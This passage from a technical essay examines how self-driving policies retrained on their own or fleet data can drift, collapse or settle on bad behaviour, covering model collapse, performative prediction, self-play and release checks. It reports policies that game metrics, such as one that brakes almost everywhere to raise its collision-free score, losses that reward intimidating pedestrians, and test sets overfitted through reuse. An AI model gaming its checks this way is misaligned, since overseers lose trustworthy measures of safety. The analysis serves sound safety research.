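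Ott finds the same contrast in linear regression, where a model predicts a number from $d$ inputs. Each round draws $m$ new inputs, labels them with the previous model's predictions plus random noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and fits a new model. If each batch replaces the last, the expected error after $k$ rounds is

$$\frac{k\,\sigma^2 d}{m-d-1},$$

which grows without limit. If the developer keeps all batches, it is

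$$\sigma^2 d\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{j\,(jm-d-1)},$$

which levels off. With 10 inputs, 1,000 examples a round and 100 rounds, the error is about $1.01\,\sigma^2$ in the first case and $0.016\,\sigma^2$ in the second.

These proofs assume that the errors average out to zero. A policy that drifts towards the kerb violates this assumption because its error is systematic. Suppose the original human drivers kept 50 cm from the kerb, and each version of the policy passes 1 cm closer, on average, than the drives it learned from. The table gives the average distance in the training data after 30 rounds.

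| What the developer trains on | Average distance after 30 rounds |
|---|---|
| Only the newest version's driving | 20 cm |
| Everything so far, with each round doubling the total | 35 cm |
| A fixed mix of one tenth human and nine tenths model driving | 41 cm |
| Everything so far, with each round adding the same amount | 47 cm |
| A fixed mix of half human and half model driving | 49 cm |

Keeping everything slows the drift without stopping it. With equal batches, the total shift is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, a sum that grows very slowly but has no upper limit. A fixed share of human driving does set a limit. If a share $\lambda$ of the data is the newest version's driving and each version adds an error $b$, the shift settles at

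$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\,b .$$

The row with doubling is relevant to a growing fleet. Larger samples reduce random error, which is why Ott's variance does not vanish when the samples grow fast enough. But if the additional data come from the policy's own driving, they also give the policy's systematic error more weight.

Results on how much model output is safe to train on appear to conflict. Xie and Hu report findings that even a small synthetic share can cause collapse and that larger models make it worse. They also report findings that mixed training is safe below a limit that depends on the task, and that a high enough share of real data keeps models stable. Part of the disagreement is over what collapse means, since Ott notes that the literature uses at least eight definitions. Suppose 1 per cent of the training targets come from a model that drives 30 cm too close to the kerb. The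 average target is then off by 3 mm, however much data the developer collects. No passenger would notice this error, but it counts as collapse if the definition includes any error that more data can't remove, and not if the error has to grow from round to round.

Xie and Hu also describe collapse as almost impossible to reverse, which is true of a loop that has lost its original data. A developer of driving models who has stored the human recordings separately can go back to them, if the logs record who or what was driving.

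Several companies' automated cars may also share the same roads, so that each company's traffic model learns partly from the others' policies. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) analyses generative models that train on one another's output. It proves that small disturbances die out if each model gives little enough weight to synthetic data, and that this weight must be smaller when the models respond strongly to each other. Exchanging data also tends to make the models more alike. The experiments used artificial data and small images, so the results apply to traffic only by analogy. Even a stable set of models could settle on the same bad driving behaviour.

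### What a filter can and can't do

Developers can also check model output before training on it. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Spend Wisely*, study a loop in which a model generates samples, an outside reward decides which to keep, and the model trains on those. In their simplest case, the samples follow a normal distribution with mean $\theta_t$ and a fixed variance $\sigma^2$. The filter keeps a sample $x$ with probability $e^{-x^2/2\kappa^2}$, so it prefers values near zero, and a small $\kappa$ makes it strict. With unlimited samples, the next mean is

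$$\theta_{t+1}=\frac{\theta_t}{1+\sigma^2/\kappa^2}.$$

Let $x$ be the distance from the proper line and let $\sigma=\kappa$. A policy that drives 30 cm off the proper line will be 15 cm off after one round of training on its own filtered driving, and 7.5 cm off after two. It improves because the filter adds information that the policy lacked.

With a limited number of samples, random error remains. Yang and colleagues prove that if every round keeps the same number $n_0$ of samples, the final reward falls short of the best possible by at least a constant times $1/\sqrt{n_0}$, with probability at least 1/4. Increasing the number each round removes this shortfall, under assumptions about how smooth the loss is and how it relates to the reward. In their experiments on image denoising and school mathematics, increasing the number of samples each round worked better than keeping it constant.

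The example assumes that the filter selects for the right behaviour and that the variance stays fixed, and both assumptions matter a great deal for driving. If a critic rates a distance of 20 cm from the kerb highest, the same formula leads the policy to 20 cm. Fixing the variance rules out any loss of variety. If each round refitted the variance too, the first selection with $\sigma=\kappa$ would halve it. A filter can remove bad driving, but it doesn't preserve a rare kind of good driving unless someone designs it to.

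Driving has outside checks that most text lacks. A simulator can detect a collision or a wheel over the road edge without relying on a model's judgement. These checks should catch a policy that learns to hit things, but they give no signal when the car passes 20 cm from the kerb, and little information about whether it yields politely or hesitates too long. For those questions, developers use human judgement or models that imitate it.

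### A teacher model that labels the driver's own plans

*DriveFoundry* uses an annotation model as the teacher. People first correct automatic assessments of recorded drives for safety, comfort, efficiency, obeying the rules and following the route, and the annotation model is trained on the corrected assessments. The driving model then proposes several plans for each scene, the annotation model marks any problems, and the driving model learns to predict those marks. On the road, the driving model uses its predictions, together with fixed rules, to choose among its own plans.

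The driving model thus learns from one model's opinion of its own output. How much can that help? *DriveFoundry* splits the loss from a decision into two parts:

$$\text{loss}=\big(V^{*}-V_{\text{best candidate}}\big)+\big(V_{\text{best candidate}}-V_{\text{chosen}}\big),$$

where $V^*$ is the value of the best possible plan. Better marks reduce the second part. They can't reduce the first, because if every candidate passes the kerb at 20 cm, even a perfect judge has to pick one of them. The developers address this in an earlier training stage by searching for alternative plans, which human experts and other models assess.

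To save computation, the developers collect the marks before reinforcement learning begins, using the plans the model produces at that stage. As reinforcement learning changes the plans, the marks describe the current ones less and less well. The annotation model would have to generalise to driving it has never evaluated, or the developers would have to collect new marks.

This loop is not entirely closed, because the human corrections improve the annotation model as well as the driving data. Each record also stores its source, confidence and version, which would let the developers limit the share of machine-made labels or withdraw those from an annotation model found to be faulty. *DriveFoundry*'s headline results compare the finished model with other developers' models, so they don't show whether repeated rounds of machine-made labels help or harm.

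### Five rounds of training on failures

*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, from November 2026, reports results for each round. The researchers rebuilt 140 real street scenes in a simulator and added a parked vehicle and a pedestrian who walks out from behind it into the car's path. They adjusted the difficulty by varying the time to collision when the pedestrian first becomes visible, from 1.1 to 2 seconds. Each scene has a control version with the same parked vehicle but no pedestrian.

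After each round, the researchers measure how often the policy fails at each of four difficulty levels and generate new scenes in proportion to those failure rates. For example, failure rates of 60, 40, 20 and 5 per cent would divide 400 new scenes into 192, 128, 64 and 16. A rule-based expert drives each scene, slowing to 4 m/s before the parked vehicle and braking when the pedestrian appears, and the policy learns to copy it. Four fifths of the training samples come from the original recordings of real driving.

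The table gives the share of plans without a predicted collision in held-out test scenes, at moments from half a second before the pedestrian appears until the expert has nearly stopped.

| Model | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26.1% | 39.6% | 51.9% | 54.4% | 57.8% | 57.9% |
| ReCogDrive | 39.0% | 66.7% | 70.8% | 75.1% | 74.6% | 76.5% |
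| LAW | 96.7% | 78.6% | 78.5% | 79.6% | 79.5% | 79.1% |

AutoVLA and ReCogDrive gained most in the first two rounds, and neither declined much afterwards. LAW's starting figure is misleadingly high because the original model braked unnecessarily at every control moment. Training stopped the unnecessary braking but led to some collisions.

The researchers also tested whether the feedback or the repetition was responsible. They trained ReCogDrive in six ways, for 100,000 steps each. In each row with two figures, both versions used the same generated data.

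| How the researchers chose new scenes | Several rounds | One stage |
|---|---|---|
| By failures, updated after each round | 75.1% | not tested |
| By failures after round 1 only | 72.3% | not tested |
| Equal numbers at each difficulty | 69.1% | 69.5% |
| At random | 69.1% | 67.6% |

Without failure feedback, dividing the training into rounds changed the results by at most 1.5 percentage points, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. Choosing scenes based on failures added 3 to 6 points to the multi-round results. The advantage of updating the failure rates is less certain because it amounts to about 30 of 1,089 test moments, and all 1,089 come from 200 events in only 20 street scenes.

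These results are encouraging for repeated training, but they can't settle the dispute about collapse, because the theory gives no reason to expect collapse under these conditions. In these rounds the policy's output affects only which scenes are chosen. The expert supplies the correct path, real recordings make up most of the training data, and a new version replaces the old one only if it does better on a fixed set of development scenes.

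The researchers showed the value of two of the safeguards by removing them. Without the acceptance rule, a fourth-round version of ReCogDrive that scored 70.1 per cent replaced one that scored 75.1. Without real recordings in the mix, the pedestrian score rose to 79.6 per cent, but the error on the original driving data grew by 41 per cent, compared with 4 per cent when half the mix was real. Xie and Hu would call this rise in error *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a new task overwrites an old one. They distinguish it from collapse because it can happen without model-made data.

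A policy can score much higher on a check that covers only crashes by braking too often. When the researchers left the control scenes out of the training data, the collision-free share rose from 75.1 to 94.4 per cent. But the policy's progress in scenes without a pedestrian fell from 67 to 22 per cent of the expert's, because it had learned to brake almost everywhere.

Repeated training may also make later skills harder to learn. The researchers used four further rounds of training to teach both models to stop at stop signs. The share of correct stops reached 90 per cent when this training began from the original AutoVLA, but only 60 per cent when it began from the version already trained on pedestrians. For ReCogDrive the figures were 67 and 36 per cent. The test has just 10 independent approaches to a stop line, so the exact sizes of these gaps are unreliable. Both models kept most of their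 skill with pedestrians.

Finally, the researchers put three versions of ReCogDrive in a real van on a closed track, where a dummy pedestrian crossed behind a parked vehicle. The original passed safely in 1 of 5 trials and the version after five rounds in 4 of 5. The third, which had also practised on its own driving in the simulator, passed safely in only 2 of 5, although this practice had raised its rate of safe passages in simulation from 43 to 86 per cent. The researchers suspect that the practice improved the first half second of each plan but worsened the rest. The car replanned every half second in the simulator, but in the van each plan took about 0.8 seconds to compute, which would make the later part more important. Five trials per version are too few to confirm this.

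### Large gains from generated scenes

*SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) chooses new scenes based on why the policy failed as well as where. Its system looks for moments when the policy attends to irrelevant parts of the image, is unsure of its decision or changes its controls abruptly. A vision-language model diagnoses the fault, and a language model writes a new scene to provoke the same fault. The system discards scenes that break the laws of physics or make a crash unavoidable. The policy then trains on its original data and the new scenes.

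Average success across five kinds of dangerous situation rose from 22–37 per cent, depending on the driving model, to 86–93 per cent. With two earlier scene generators, it reached 42–54 and 58–70 per cent. Do and colleagues attribute the difference to the diagnosis.

The size of the gain is somewhat uncertain. The test scenes come from a pool of scenes that the compared methods generated, so they resemble the training scenes, and the paper doesn't explain how it kept the two sets apart. It also describes a loop of repeated rounds but reports results only before and after retraining. It doesn't specify where the correct action in each new scene comes from. Its formula pairs every scene with the current policy's drive, which would be a poor example to copy if it failed.

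Neither of these studies of generated scenes tests whether driving policies collapse. A direct test would train several generations of policies on their predecessors' driving, vary the share of human recordings, and measure what happens to rare manoeuvres. RoaD's guided rollouts come closer, because the policy copies its own drives, filtered using a human recording. But the rise in collisions in its second round isn't clear evidence of collapse, since longer training on the first round's drives had almost the same effect.

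## What happens when other road users adapt to the model?

Other road users learn how automated cars behave and adapt to them. If an automated car always stops when a pedestrian steps off the kerb, people who cross the same street every day notice and no longer wait for a gap. The fleet's new logs then contain more cases of pedestrians stepping out. The next version trains on those logs, so it predicts stepping out more often and slows down earlier. That makes stepping out even safer, so more people do it. After several versions, the car may crawl along a street where a human driver would keep a normal speed.

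The reverse can happen with a car that brakes late. Pedestrians learn to wait for it, and the next version, trained on logs of them waiting, slows down even less. This endangers anyone who hasn't learned to wait, such as a child or a visitor.

Both cases are invented, but they show that this hazard is hard to correct because the logs are accurate. Pedestrians have changed their behavior, so a random sample of trips confirms the trend, and reviewers find no wrong labels. Having people drive some of the cars doesn't solve the problem either, because those logs record how pedestrians treat human drivers, which may no longer be how they treat the fleet.

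### When retraining settles and when it runs away

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) sets out a mathematical theory of models that change what they predict. In one of its examples, a bank charges a borrower a higher interest rate because its model rates them as risky, and the higher rate makes default more likely. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the name to the philosophy of language, where saying "I promise" is called performative because it makes a promise instead of describing one.

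Let $\theta$ be the model's parameters and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ the distribution of data once that model is in use. Retraining on the newest data $Z$ with a loss $\ell$ gives

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

Three numbers determine whether this settles. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ (no longer an error rate) is the most that the data can shift per unit of change in the parameters. The curvature $\gamma$ describes how sharply, at the least, the loss rises as the parameters move away from their best value. The smoothness $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change. Perdomo and colleagues prove that each retraining multiplies the difference between any two models by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. Retraining therefore converges to a single stable model if

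$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta},$$

or in words, if the world's response is weak relative to the curvature of the loss.

On the street with the pedestrians, let the model have one parameter, the predicted share of waiting pedestrians who step out. Suppose 10 per cent do so in front of human drivers, and each percentage point that the model predicts above or below 10 shifts the real share by $r$ points:

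$$s=10+r\,(\theta-10).$$

If the loss is the squared error, $\beta$ equals $\gamma$, so the theorem's factor is $r$. The table shows the predictions of successive versions when each trains only on the newest logs.

| Response factor $r$ | First version | After 1 retraining | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, cautious start | 14% | 12% | 11% | 10.5% | 10.3% | 10.1% |
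| 1.2, cautious start | 14% | 14.8% | 15.8% | 16.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| 1.2, assertive start | 6% | 5.2% | 4.2% | 3.1% | 1.7% | 0.0% |

A cautious start does no lasting harm with a factor of 0.5, but with a factor of 1.2 the share of pedestrians who step out keeps rising until all of them do, after 18 retrainings. The assertive start leads to a model that predicts that nobody will step out.

Keeping older data in a fleet loop slows both the runaway and the recovery. If every version trains on all the data so far, in equal batches, five retrainings take the cautious start to 15.3 per cent when $r$ is 1.2, compared with 20.0 per cent without the older data. When $r$ is 0.5, they bring it down to 11.8 per cent, compared with 10.1 per cent.

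Several companies' cars may share the street. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) studies learners who all retrain on a population that reacts to all of them. Suppose two fleets each have a response factor of 0.6, so that either would settle if it were the only one. If pedestrians treat all automated cars alike and both models predict 14 per cent, the real share becomes 10 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.6 × 4 = 14.8 per cent, the same as in the row with a factor of 1.2. Narang and colleagues prove that retraining can still reach a stable set of models under certain conditions, but a developer who measures only the response to its own cars can't tell whether those conditions hold.

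The response can also make the prediction wrong. In an example from Kehrenberg and colleagues, a navigation app recommends the fastest route, and so many drivers take it that it is no longer the fastest. In an extreme case from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half, and 1 whenever it predicts less. With repeated retraining, the model's predictions then alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

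The convergence theorem, like DAgger's guarantee, requires a convex loss, so it doesn't cover a driving model built on a neural network. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the theorem's conditions is missing. If the loss has no curvature, retraining can jump between two extremes however weak the response to the model is.

Their guarantee for limited data also halves the permitted sensitivity, and the number of samples required grows exponentially with the number of values in each data point, which is in the millions for a camera image. Even with ten values, getting twice as close to the stable model takes about 1,000 times as many samples, ignoring logarithmic factors.

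The basic theory also assumes that the environment has no memory and, as Kehrenberg and colleagues put it, reacts to each model as if it were the first one deployed. But pedestrians have habits. If a developer replaces an overcautious version with a more assertive one, people may keep stepping out as they learned to do with the old version. The change could be dangerous for a while even if it eventually made the street safer. Researchers have since extended the theory to environments with memory.

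### A stable model can still be a bad one

Even when retraining settles, it may not settle on the best model. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best one for the data that it brings about:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{PS}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_{\mathrm{PS}})}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

It is *performatively optimal* if no other model does better on the data which that other model would bring about:

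$$\theta_{\mathrm{PO}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

In the second formula, the data change with the candidate model. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose bias grows with the forecast at rate $\varepsilon$. If $\mu$ is the bias without any forecast, the stable parameter is $\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ and the optimal one is $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$. With $\mu=0.2$ and $\varepsilon=0.2$, the stable parameter is 0.25 and the optimal one is 0.33.

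In the pedestrian example with $r=0.5$, the stable model correctly predicts that 10 per cent of pedestrians will step out, and its average squared error is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. A model that always predicts zero drives more assertively, so only 5 per cent step out. It is wrong about every one of them, but its average squared error is 0.05, the lowest that any prediction can achieve here. The error is lower because pedestrians who are afraid of the car are easier to predict. A developer looking for the performative optimum would therefore need a loss that measures harm, because one that measures only prediction error can reward intimidation.

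When other road users respond only weakly to the model, the stable and optimal solutions are close together. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between them is at most $2L_z\varepsilon/\gamma$, where $L_z$ is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the data. But only stability is easy to check. A developer can retrain a model on its own logs and see whether it changes, whereas checking optimality, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, means comparing the model with every alternative on the data each would produce. A policy that has stopped changing from release to release may therefore have settled into interacting poorly with other road users.

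### From predictions to policies

Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, extend the theory to policies that act. The policy now changes both the rewards and the probabilities of what happens next. Let $V_{\pi}^{\pi'}$ be the total reward that policy $\pi'$ earns in a world that has adapted to policy $\pi$. A policy is stable if

$$\pi\in\arg\max_{\pi'}V_{\pi}^{\pi'},$$

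and optimal if it maximises $V_{\pi}^{\pi}$, its reward in the world that has adapted to it.

A small example from the paper shows how far apart these can be. The policy repeatedly chooses between actions $a$ and $b$. If it chooses $a$ with probability $\theta$, the reward is $\tfrac12-\varepsilon\theta$ for $a$ and $\tfrac12+\varepsilon\theta$ for $b$. In traffic, $a$ could be letting another driver merge and $b$ going first. Other drivers are more willing to make room for a car that sometimes makes room for them. Going first has the higher reward as long as the policy sometimes gives way, so retraining leads it to stop letting anyone in. Other drivers then stop making room too, which removes the advantage of going first, and every decision earns $\tfrac12$. A policy that gave way one time in four would earn an average of $\tfrac12+\varepsilon/8$, or 0.525 with $\varepsilon=0.2$.

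Mandal and colleagues mention automated vehicles as one motivation for their theory. They write that a deployed car might change how pedestrians and other cars behave, so that it ends up driving in an environment quite different from the one its designers had in mind. They cite earlier work for this claim and collect no traffic data themselves.

Their convergence guarantee requires a finite number of situations and actions, and a world that responds smoothly to the policy. It also requires *regularisation*, a penalty on policies that concentrate on a few situations and actions. The weight $\lambda$ of this penalty must exceed

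$$\frac{12\,S^{3/2}\,(2\varepsilon_r+5S\varepsilon_p)}{(1-\gamma)^4},$$

where $S$ is the number of situations, $\varepsilon_r$ and $\varepsilon_p$ are the sensitivities of the rewards and of the transitions, and $\gamma$ is now the discount factor for later rewards. With 100 situations, a discount factor of 0.9, fixed rewards and a transition sensitivity of only 0.001, $\lambda$ must exceed 60 million. If each step earns at most 1 point, the total reward is at most 10, so a policy trained with that penalty would hardly respond to the reward at all.

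The requirement is probably much stricter than necessary. In the paper's experiments, a program was repeatedly retrained to guide a figure across a small grid, while simulated followers could overrule its moves. With $\lambda=1$, retraining converged when the followers adapted gradually to the program's policy, but failed to converge when they reacted very sharply.

Learning from a limited number of logs also requires the deployed policy to sometimes do what the best policy for the changed world would do. If the best policy sometimes keeps going, logs from a car that always yields are not enough, because they contain no examples of how pedestrians respond to a car that keeps going. Mandal and colleagues leave general function approximation, which includes neural networks, to later work and warn that a stable policy might not exist in that setting.

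### Self-play: traffic made of copies

The same problem arises in simulation when copies of the policy drive the other cars. In this kind of training, called *self-play*, the traffic adapts to every update immediately. Developers like it because it provides reactive traffic that improves with the policy and requires no human recordings. But the policy learns to coordinate with its own copies. When two cars meet at a narrow gap on a hill, they can avoid a collision by letting either the car going uphill or the car going downhill go first, as long as both follow the same rule. Self-play alone doesn't ensure that the copies learn the rule people use.

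*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, then at Apple, 2025) describes the largest published experiment, run in a simulator called Gigaflow. The simulator runs 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users, on distorted copies of eight maps. A single network of six million parameters controls every moving car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian and learns from all their experience by PPO. A full run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes less than ten days on eight graphics cards.

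Gigaflow guards against private conventions mainly by varying how its road users drive. Each one receives its own random weights for reaching its goal, avoiding collisions, obeying red lights and so on. Some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few are willing to drive against traffic. The policy observes the weights of the road user it controls but not those of the others, so it has to cope with a range of behaviour it can't know in advance.

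Without further training, the policy beat the previous best results on benchmarks in CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, a simulator based on Waymo's public recordings. It had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenes and 187 in 44,097 Waymax scenes. In their own review of the Waymax collisions, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault.

The best-known figure from "Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play" is an average of 17.5 years of driving, or more than 3 million km, between incidents. It comes from traffic made entirely of copies of the policy, all set to prioritise safety, with less random disturbance than in training. It shows that careful copies drive very safely around each other, but it doesn't predict how often the policy would crash among people.

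The abstract also describes the recorded scenes as "amidst human drivers", which overstates the test. The scenes come from recordings of human driving, but nuPlan and Waymax control the other vehicles with variants of the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's speed mainly from its distance to the car in front. CARLA's traffic is also rule-based. Beating these benchmarks shows that the policy can cope with traffic it didn't train with, but not that it can negotiate with human drivers. In Waymo's traffic-simulation contest, the policy scored 0.62 for realism, which is respectable for one trained without human driving data but lower than the scores of the learned traffic models compared earlier. Gigaflow's simulated pedestrians are another weakness. *SHRED* (2026), which trains separate kinds of road user, points out that Gigaflow's pedestrians and cyclists have the same dynamics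 and way of choosing goals as its vehicles.

### Self-play policies among strangers

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, tested what happens when the other cars are no longer copies of the policy. They trained a policy by self-play in PufferDrive, a very fast simulator, and ran it with different kinds of traffic in 1,000 difficult scenes from Waymo's recordings. A scene scores zero if the policy causes a collision, leaves the road or doesn't reach its goal. Otherwise it scores up to 100 for comfort and position in the lane. SMART, the traffic model that was hardly disturbed in Schofield and colleagues' tests, is the closest to human traffic that reacts, because it was trained on human recordings.

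| Planner | Among copies of the self-play policy | Among SMART traffic | Among replayed human traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play policy | 59.5 | 48.5 | 38.8 |
| PDM, a rule-based planner | 29.1 | 30.4 | 20.6 |
| SMART as a planner | 33.3 | 36.2 | 37.7 |
| PDM, with the self-play policy as a fallback | 59.4 | 54.1 | 41.7 |

The self-play policy lost 11 points when SMART traffic replaced copies of itself. PDM and the SMART planner did slightly better in SMART traffic than among those copies, so SMART traffic isn't simply harder. The self-play policy was still well ahead of both. Much of what it had learned carried over, but some depended on driving among its own copies. Replayed traffic can't react, so the last column is weaker evidence about conventions.

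More self-play didn't steadily reduce the policy's at-fault collisions among cars using the Intelligent Driver Model. Over 100 billion steps of training, its collision rate among these cars was about ten times higher than among copies of itself, where it stayed near zero. Distelzweig and colleagues believe that Gigaflow's random reward weights narrow this gap but require far more training. Their main comparison doesn't test this because it leaves out Gigaflow's policy. The combined planner uses the self-play policy only when every plan from the rules scores zero, and it first checks the policy's suggested actions in a short simulation. It lost only about 5 points in SMART traffic.

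The clearest example of a convention that people don't share comes from a University of Tartu attempt to reproduce Gigaflow. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to use the policies. They set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a give-way line. Copies of the policy drove both cars, which never collided, but the car on the main road yielded in 59 per cent of the encounters. When the researchers hid the line from the policy, the outcome changed in only one encounter.

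Much of this is due to the reward, which penalised collisions but not crossing the line without giving way, so any arrangement that kept the cars apart was good enough. A human driver on the main road expects the other car to wait. The convention that works among copies of the policy could therefore cause a crash if the policy pulls out of the side road and relies on the human to yield.

The policy behaved inconsistently with pedestrians too. It stopped in 39 per cent of 64 scenes in which a pedestrian was waiting at a crossing. When the pedestrian was already walking across, it stopped in 14 per cent of scenes, drove behind the pedestrian in 71 per cent and drove in front in 15 per cent. Pedestrians in training followed fixed paths whatever the car did, so the policy could not learn how they respond to a car that slows down or keeps going.

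Tests with other traffic showed the same reliance on cooperation. In CARLA, the policy sometimes pulled out to pass a car while another was approaching, and then both braked and neither made way. Of 56 failures examined in Waymax, 11 per cent occurred when the policy moved into another car's lane and that car hit it. These policies are a tenth of Gigaflow's size, and the one in the road-rule tests was trained on only 57 years of driving, so their failures don't show that Gigaflow has the same faults.

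Several groups try to keep self-play close to human conventions. *SPACeR* (2025) names divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads, and rewards the policy for behaving as a model of human driving would predict. An earlier method, HR-PPO, adds an imitation loss based on a small number of human recordings. *TerraZero* (2026) notes the drawbacks: *SPACeR* needs a separate reference model, and HR-PPO ties the policy to recorded driving. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach. Such methods should help a policy learn who goes first at a junction, but human recordings don't show how people will behave once they are used to automated cars.

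### Measuring adaptation on real roads

None of the studies in this section follows the full cycle, in which people adapt to a released version, developers train the next version on the changed logs, and people adapt again. Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on simulated loan applicants, Mandal and colleagues used their grid, and the self-play experiments ran entirely in simulation. These studies show that the cycle can become unstable and that policies can come to depend on their partners' habits, but they can't show how strongly pedestrians or drivers respond to a real fleet.

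Companies with driverless fleets are in the best position to study how other road users adapt, since their logs record how people react to each version of the model. But logs from one version aren't enough to tell whether people changed because of the car. If more pedestrians step into the road this year, the reason could be a new school on the street.

A developer could estimate the response factor by running two versions of the model at the same time in similar districts. Suppose one predicts that 10 per cent of waiting pedestrians will step out and the other predicts 14 per cent. If the real shares are 10 and 12 per cent, the factor is about 0.5, and if they are 10 and 14.8 per cent, it is about 1.2. With 10,000 waiting pedestrians in each district, chance would usually shift each share by only about 0.3 percentage points. A harder problem is that a short trial would probably underestimate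 the factor, because habits may take months to form and people walk from one district to another. The trial could then make a loop that runs away look like one that settles.

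## Do checks before and after release catch what the loop gets wrong?

Before releasing a retrained policy to every car, the developer can test it on scenarios kept out of training, compare it with the current version, and release it to a few cars first. Once the policy is on the road, separate software can check each planned path, engineers can monitor the results, and the developer can restore the old version if something goes wrong. The table gives one error each safeguard can catch and one it can miss.

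| Safeguard | An error it can stop | An error it can let through |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out test set | The policy has memorised its training scenes | The simulator is wrong in the same way in training and test scenes |
| Acceptance only if the new version is better | A training round makes the driving worse | Both versions pass the kerb at 20 cm |
| Staged release | A frequent fault appears only on real roads | Pedestrians change their habits over several months |
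| Independent check of the planned path | The plan would hit something | The plan is illegal or rude but hits nothing |
| Monitoring | Something that the developer counts becomes more common | The policy stops making difficult left turns |
| Rollback | A fault came with the newest version | Logs from the faulty version are already in the training data |

### How a test set wears out

Held-out scenes can't reveal an error they share with the training scenes. New scenes from comma.ai's reprojection simulator, for example, would have contained the same image flaws that its policy used for steering. Another October 2026 survey, which shares the title *Physical AI* with the Shanghai monograph, warns of such shared errors in robots generally. It adds that an improving policy may reach situations the simulator represents badly. Developers therefore need to recheck the simulator against physical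 tests, even if it hasn't changed since the last release.

A test set also becomes less reliable with use. *Physical AI* warns that repeatedly using the same held-out set to accept or reject new versions gradually fits the policy to that set, even though no training round uses its scenes.

Suppose the test set has 1,000 scenes and the policy passes 900. The developers try a small change that makes the driving neither better nor worse but alters the result in 10 scenes, each equally likely to change in either direction. They keep the change only if the total rises. On average they gain 1.2 scenes per attempt, because they discard the changes that lower the total. After 20 such attempts the policy passes about 925 of the scenes, but it would still pass only 90 per cent of new ones. The developers' choices have carried information about the test scenes into the policy.

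Reusing a larger test set produces smaller false gains. With 100,000 scenes and the same share of altered results, 20 attempts would produce a false gain of about 0.25 percentage points instead of 2.5. Developers can measure the false gain by running the current policy on new scenes from the same source and comparing its scores on the old and new scenes.

The Shanghai team's remedy is to refresh the test set, but if the fleet's upload triggers supply the new scenes, those scenes will have the same gaps as the training data. The developers also have to run the old version of the model on the new scenes, because scores from two different sets aren't comparable.

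*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes a release test that runs each release candidate through simulated scenarios and assesses collisions and serious injuries. An accompanying analysis tracks which scenarios Waymo carried over from earlier releases and which it created for a change in where or how the cars operate. Such a record can help engineers notice when reused scenarios have become a less reliable test, since a score that rises only on the old scenarios is suspicious.

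Another defence is to choose versions using one dataset and evaluate the result on another. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* used development scenes to accept or reject each version and reported results on a sealed set. The sealed set stays reliable only as long as nobody uses its results to choose the next version.

### Better on average and worse somewhere

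The acceptance rule in that study kept a worse version from replacing a better one, but it compared them only by the share of plans without a predicted collision. Such a rule would favour a policy that brakes almost everywhere, like the one trained without pedestrian-free scenes, over one that still drives at normal speed.

An average can hide a regression too. If a new version fixes 40 of 1,000 scenes and breaks 20 others, its score rises by 2 percentage points. But if all 20 broken scenes involved stopped school buses, the new version would be worse despite its higher score.

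A rule that rejects any new version for failing a scene the old one passed is too strict when simulated traffic varies from run to run. Suppose a policy passes each of 1,000 scenes 99.9 per cent of the time. The chance that it fails at least one of them in a given run is 63 per cent, so the rule would often reject an unchanged policy.

Developers can instead set a limit for each type of scene, if they have enough scenes of that type. A policy that passes 20 out of 20 school-bus scenes could still have a true failure rate of almost 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. It takes about 300 scenes without a failure to rule out a rate above 1 per cent.

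Any such tolerance also needs a fixed older version as a reference. Otherwise, small losses can add up from release to release, as with the shrinking distance from the kerb.

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* describes a broader set of checks, twelve criteria that the company published in 2025 and applies before releasing safety-relevant software, entering a new area or introducing a new vehicle. They cover whether the system meets its stated requirements, how well it performs where it will drive, whether Waymo has reduced the known risks, and whether monitoring is in place to catch new ones. Internal committees, including Waymo's Safety Board, oversee the decision and compare the remaining risk with targets set in advance.

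A policy can't pass twelve criteria by improving a single number while making everything else worse. The criteria offer less protection if several depend on Waymo's simulator and critic, which share a base model with the policy.

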